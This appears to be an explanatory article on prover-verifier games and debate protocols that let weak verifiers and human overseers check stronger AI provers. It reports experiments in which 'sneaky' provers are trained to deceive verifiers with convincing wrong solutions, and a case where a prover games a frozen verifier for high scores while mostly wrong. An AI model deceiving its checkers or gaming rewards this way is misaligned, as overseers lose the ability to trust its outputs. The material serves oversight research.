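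In each round, they trained a fresh verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds' provers. They then froze the verifier and trained a fresh prover against it by reinforcement learning. A prompt told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. The prover earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, provided they were correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role.

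The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers attacked them with newly trained sneaky provers, using three reward schemes. Against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

Training failed when the verifier was too small or too large. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote garbled solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused either failure.

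To test whether people benefited too, the researchers had 75 contractors judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each, and collected about 16,000 judgements. A prover trained only to get the right answer became very accurate, but its solutions became harder to judge and eventually almost unreadable. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end they were as legible as those of the original model, and more often correct.

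The evidence on deception is weaker. In a pilot with ten contractors, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

Stylistic tells were a problem in these experiments too. Under one of the reward schemes, the helpful and sneaky provers' solutions became so different in style that a very small classifier could tell them apart. A verifier can then do well in training by recognizing which prover wrote a solution, without learning to check the mathematics. Under the scheme that worked best, the two styles were easy to separate in early rounds but nearly indistinguishable by the last.

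### Separating the answer from the proof

The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the other. Kim and Lee argue that the original game confuses correctness with checkability, since a model can be wrong about some problems and still give checkable proofs for the ones it gets right.

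Their version splits the prover into a solver and a translator. The solver learns only to find correct answers, and the researchers then freeze it. The translator learns to rewrite each solution so that the verifier can check it, while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which is told the correct answer, tries to write convincing proofs of wrong answers. Kim and Lee prove that if the verifier leads, the equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which the translator keeps the solver's answers and the protocol is complete and sound.

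They tested the method on 1,024 school mathematics problems with small open models.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell by about one problem. But the comparison with the ordinary game may exaggerate the benefit of splitting the prover. Kim and Lee didn't let the ordinary prover reason before it wrote its proof, and they acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. The study shows that translation preserves nearly all of the solver's accuracy, but it included no tests with people, so it provides little evidence that the translated proofs are easier for people to check.

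### How training falls short of commitment

None of these experiments trained a leader in the full sense, one that allows for the follower's response when it chooses its rule. If v stands for the verifier's weights, p for the prover's and p* for the prover's best response, a small change in v affects the verifier's loss L by

dL/dv = ∂L/∂v + (∂L/∂p) × (dp*/dv).

The first term is the direct effect, with the prover held fixed, and the second is the effect of the prover's response. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) explains that gradient-based training can find an equilibrium in which the verifier leads if it includes this response term and the prover learns much faster than the verifier. But computing the term exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the prover, which is impractical for a large network.

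Anil and colleagues left the term out. They alternated ordinary updates, which are meant to reach a Nash equilibrium, and used the frozen-verifier test to check whether they had found an equilibrium that a leader would choose. In the bit task they updated the verifier five times for each prover update, so the prover would be the leader if speed alone decided it. Yet the prover did not learn to send blank messages, because its updates, like the verifier's, ignored the other side's response.

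In the mathematical analysis of the bit task, ordinary updates lead to the reliable protocol if the verifier learns much faster than the prover. But if the prover's updates take the verifier's response into account, the prover ends up sending only blank messages. To lead in training, a party must both adapt more slowly than the other side and anticipate its response.

Kirchner and colleagues came closer to commitment, because each verifier stayed fixed while a prover learned to respond. But each verifier learned from the mistakes of past provers and did not anticipate the next one. The researchers describe the result as an approximate local equilibrium.

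The same procedure would work badly in the inspection game. Suppose that in each round the overseer chooses the action that would have done best on average against the optimizer's past behaviour, and the optimizer then responds. When violations have occurred in more than 20 per cent of past rounds, the overseer inspects and the optimizer complies. Once the share falls below 20 per cent, the overseer stops inspecting and the optimizer violates. In the long run, the optimizer commits an uninspected violation in a fifth of rounds and the overseer inspects unnecessarily in the rest, so the overseer averages 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × (−1) = −2.8. This is worse than the −2 of simultaneous play and much worse than the −0.1 of a committed overseer.

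A verifier's task is easier if a reliable rule exists, because that rule is a best response to every prover. A verifier that finds it has no reason to change and doesn't need to randomize. But before the verifier finds the rule, training can settle into a state where the verifier ignores the prover's messages and the prover sends uninformative ones. Anil and colleagues lowered this risk by first training the prover to solve the problem itself, so that its earliest messages would contain useful information.

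### Rules that are sometimes wrong

Anil and colleagues' theorem requires a verifier that no prover can ever fool. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that this is a severe restriction, because interactive proofs, in which the verifier can ask random questions, get much of their power from tolerating a small risk of error. In theory, a verifier that asks questions and accepts this risk can check a much wider class of problems than one that reads a single proof and is never wrong.

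They call a protocol valid if the chance of rejecting a true claim and the chance of accepting a false one add up to less than 1. In one of their examples, the verifier draws one of two checks at random, with probabilities 5/8 and 3/8. A true claim passes both checks, but a false claim can pass only one, so the verifier accepts a false claim at most 5/8 of the time. If the verifier repeats this ten times with fresh draws and accepts only when the claim passes every time, the chance of accepting a false claim is below 1 per cent.

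This useful protocol isn't an equilibrium of the original game. For one kind of false claim, the protocol has the prover send a message that passes the rarer check, but the prover does better by sending one that passes the more common check. So when verifiers can make errors, a search for equilibria may miss valid protocols.

Hammond and Adam-Day repair the theorem by changing the losses. The original verifier minimized its average loss over all questions. Theirs minimizes the sum of its worst-case error rates on true claims and on false ones. With these losses, and with approximate rather than exact equilibria, a protocol is valid if and only if it is an equilibrium with the verifier leading. But the worst case is hard to train on because a sample of questions may not include it.

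They compared several protocols on two tasks. In one, the verifier had to decide whether two small networks of points and lines had the same structure. It could pick a point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Verifiers that could ask questions learned to recognize matching networks almost perfectly with a single prover's help. In Anil and colleagues' protocol, where the verifier only received a message, the prover's help made no difference.

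In the other task, GPT-4o-mini had to judge whether a program met its specification, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug. Protocols with questions raised accuracy by around 11 per cent over a verifier trained alone, the largest gain of any protocol. A later change to the training method made the lone verifier much more accurate, so part of that gain probably came from how the lone verifier was trained.

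### Verifiers with no reliable rule

None of these theorems covers the weakest verifiers. Anil and colleagues assume that the verifier can use a reliable rule, and Hammond and Adam-Day assume that it can use a valid one. The theorems of Kirchner and colleagues and of Kim and Lee put no limit on the verifier, so it could in principle recognize every correct answer without reading the proof.

A verifier with no valid rule can still commit to ignoring the prover. If it gets 70 per cent of answers right alone, its accuracy stays at 70 per cent. The danger is trusting a check that the prover can beat. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for a high score from a frozen verifier, the prover eventually learned to earn high scores while getting fewer than 20 per cent of its answers right.

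Suppose a verifier has a poor check instead of none. A prover submits programs with 100 functions each, and half of the programs have a bug in one function. The verifier has time to test five functions per program, chosen at random after it receives the program, so it catches 5 per cent of the faulty programs. If it accepts every program that passes, it is right 52.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

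The same check is much more useful if the prover can hold back a faulty program and loses something when the verifier catches one. If the prover gains 1 from an accepted faulty program and loses 39 from a caught one, it expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 39 = −1 from submitting a faulty program, so it submits only sound ones. As in the inspection game, the penalty deters the prover only if the verifier is committed to testing.

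None of the training experiments tests this kind of deterrence. A prover that tries to deceive the verifier and fails loses only the reward for success, and sneaky provers can earn that reward only by being wrong. A penalty for failing the verifier's checks also wouldn't help if true and false claims failed equally often, because it would penalize both equally. In that case, the verifier would gain nothing from moving first beyond what its own judgement provides.

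### Debates in which the prover leads

A weak judge can also use a second strong AI system to challenge the prover. In recursive debate, one system breaks a complicated claim into simpler ones, the other picks one of those to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a single small question that a person can answer.

A dishonest debater can defeat this method by hiding its error where nobody can find it. Suppose it claims that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that a factor exists, but neither can find it. The honest debater has to guess which range to dispute, and will usually guess wrong.

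In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the prover still breaks the claim into subclaims, but its opponent, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. It is rewarded for correctly predicting the direction of an error and penalized for getting the direction wrong. In the number example, the estimator can spread its doubt evenly over the ranges, and the prover can't gain from this because it doesn't know where the factor is either.

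The overseer still moves first overall, because it fixes the rules and rewards before either system chooses a strategy. Within those rules, the prover leads and the estimator follows. An honest prover can lead safely because, with a suitable argument, its strategy works against any estimator, however powerful. The estimator has to be matched to the prover's strategy. The proof builds it by starting with uniform estimates and correcting them wherever the prover could use its own abilities to distinguish them from the truth. This works only once that strategy is fixed, so the proof doesn't supply one efficient estimator that handles every prover.

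In Anil and colleagues' game, a prover that moved first did best by conveying nothing. The rewards in the debate prevent this. An honest prover with a suitable argument can guarantee itself an average payoff of R. A prover that answers correctly only half the time can get at most R/2, plus a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the prover answers almost all questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium in which it moves first.

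One condition is that the prover can answer every subclaim its argument uses. The other, called stability, is that small errors about the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose each of five true subclaims has a chance ε of being judged false. If the conclusion needs only a majority of them, the chance of getting it wrong is at most 5ε/3. If it needs all five, as in a chain of mathematical steps, the chance can be as high as 5ε.

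These multipliers multiply together over the levels of a debate, and they determine how many debates are needed for a useful training signal. With five levels, the number of debates is proportional to (5/3)⁵, or about 13, for the majority argument and to 5⁵, or 3,125, for the chain. The protocol is therefore better suited to arguments that rest on many pieces of evidence than to long proofs in which every step matters.

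The protocol may reject a true claim if the prover has only unstable arguments for it. It still protects against false claims, because the guarantee for the estimator doesn't require stability. But that guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator may need much more computing power than the prover. The bound on the estimator's size grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

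Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training the two systems toward an equilibrium in which the prover leads, but they report no experiments. An earlier version of their main theorem defined stability incorrectly, which the 2026 version corrects. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but the procedure it uses to construct one can't be run, because each step requires knowing the true answers. Training would have to find the estimator some other way.
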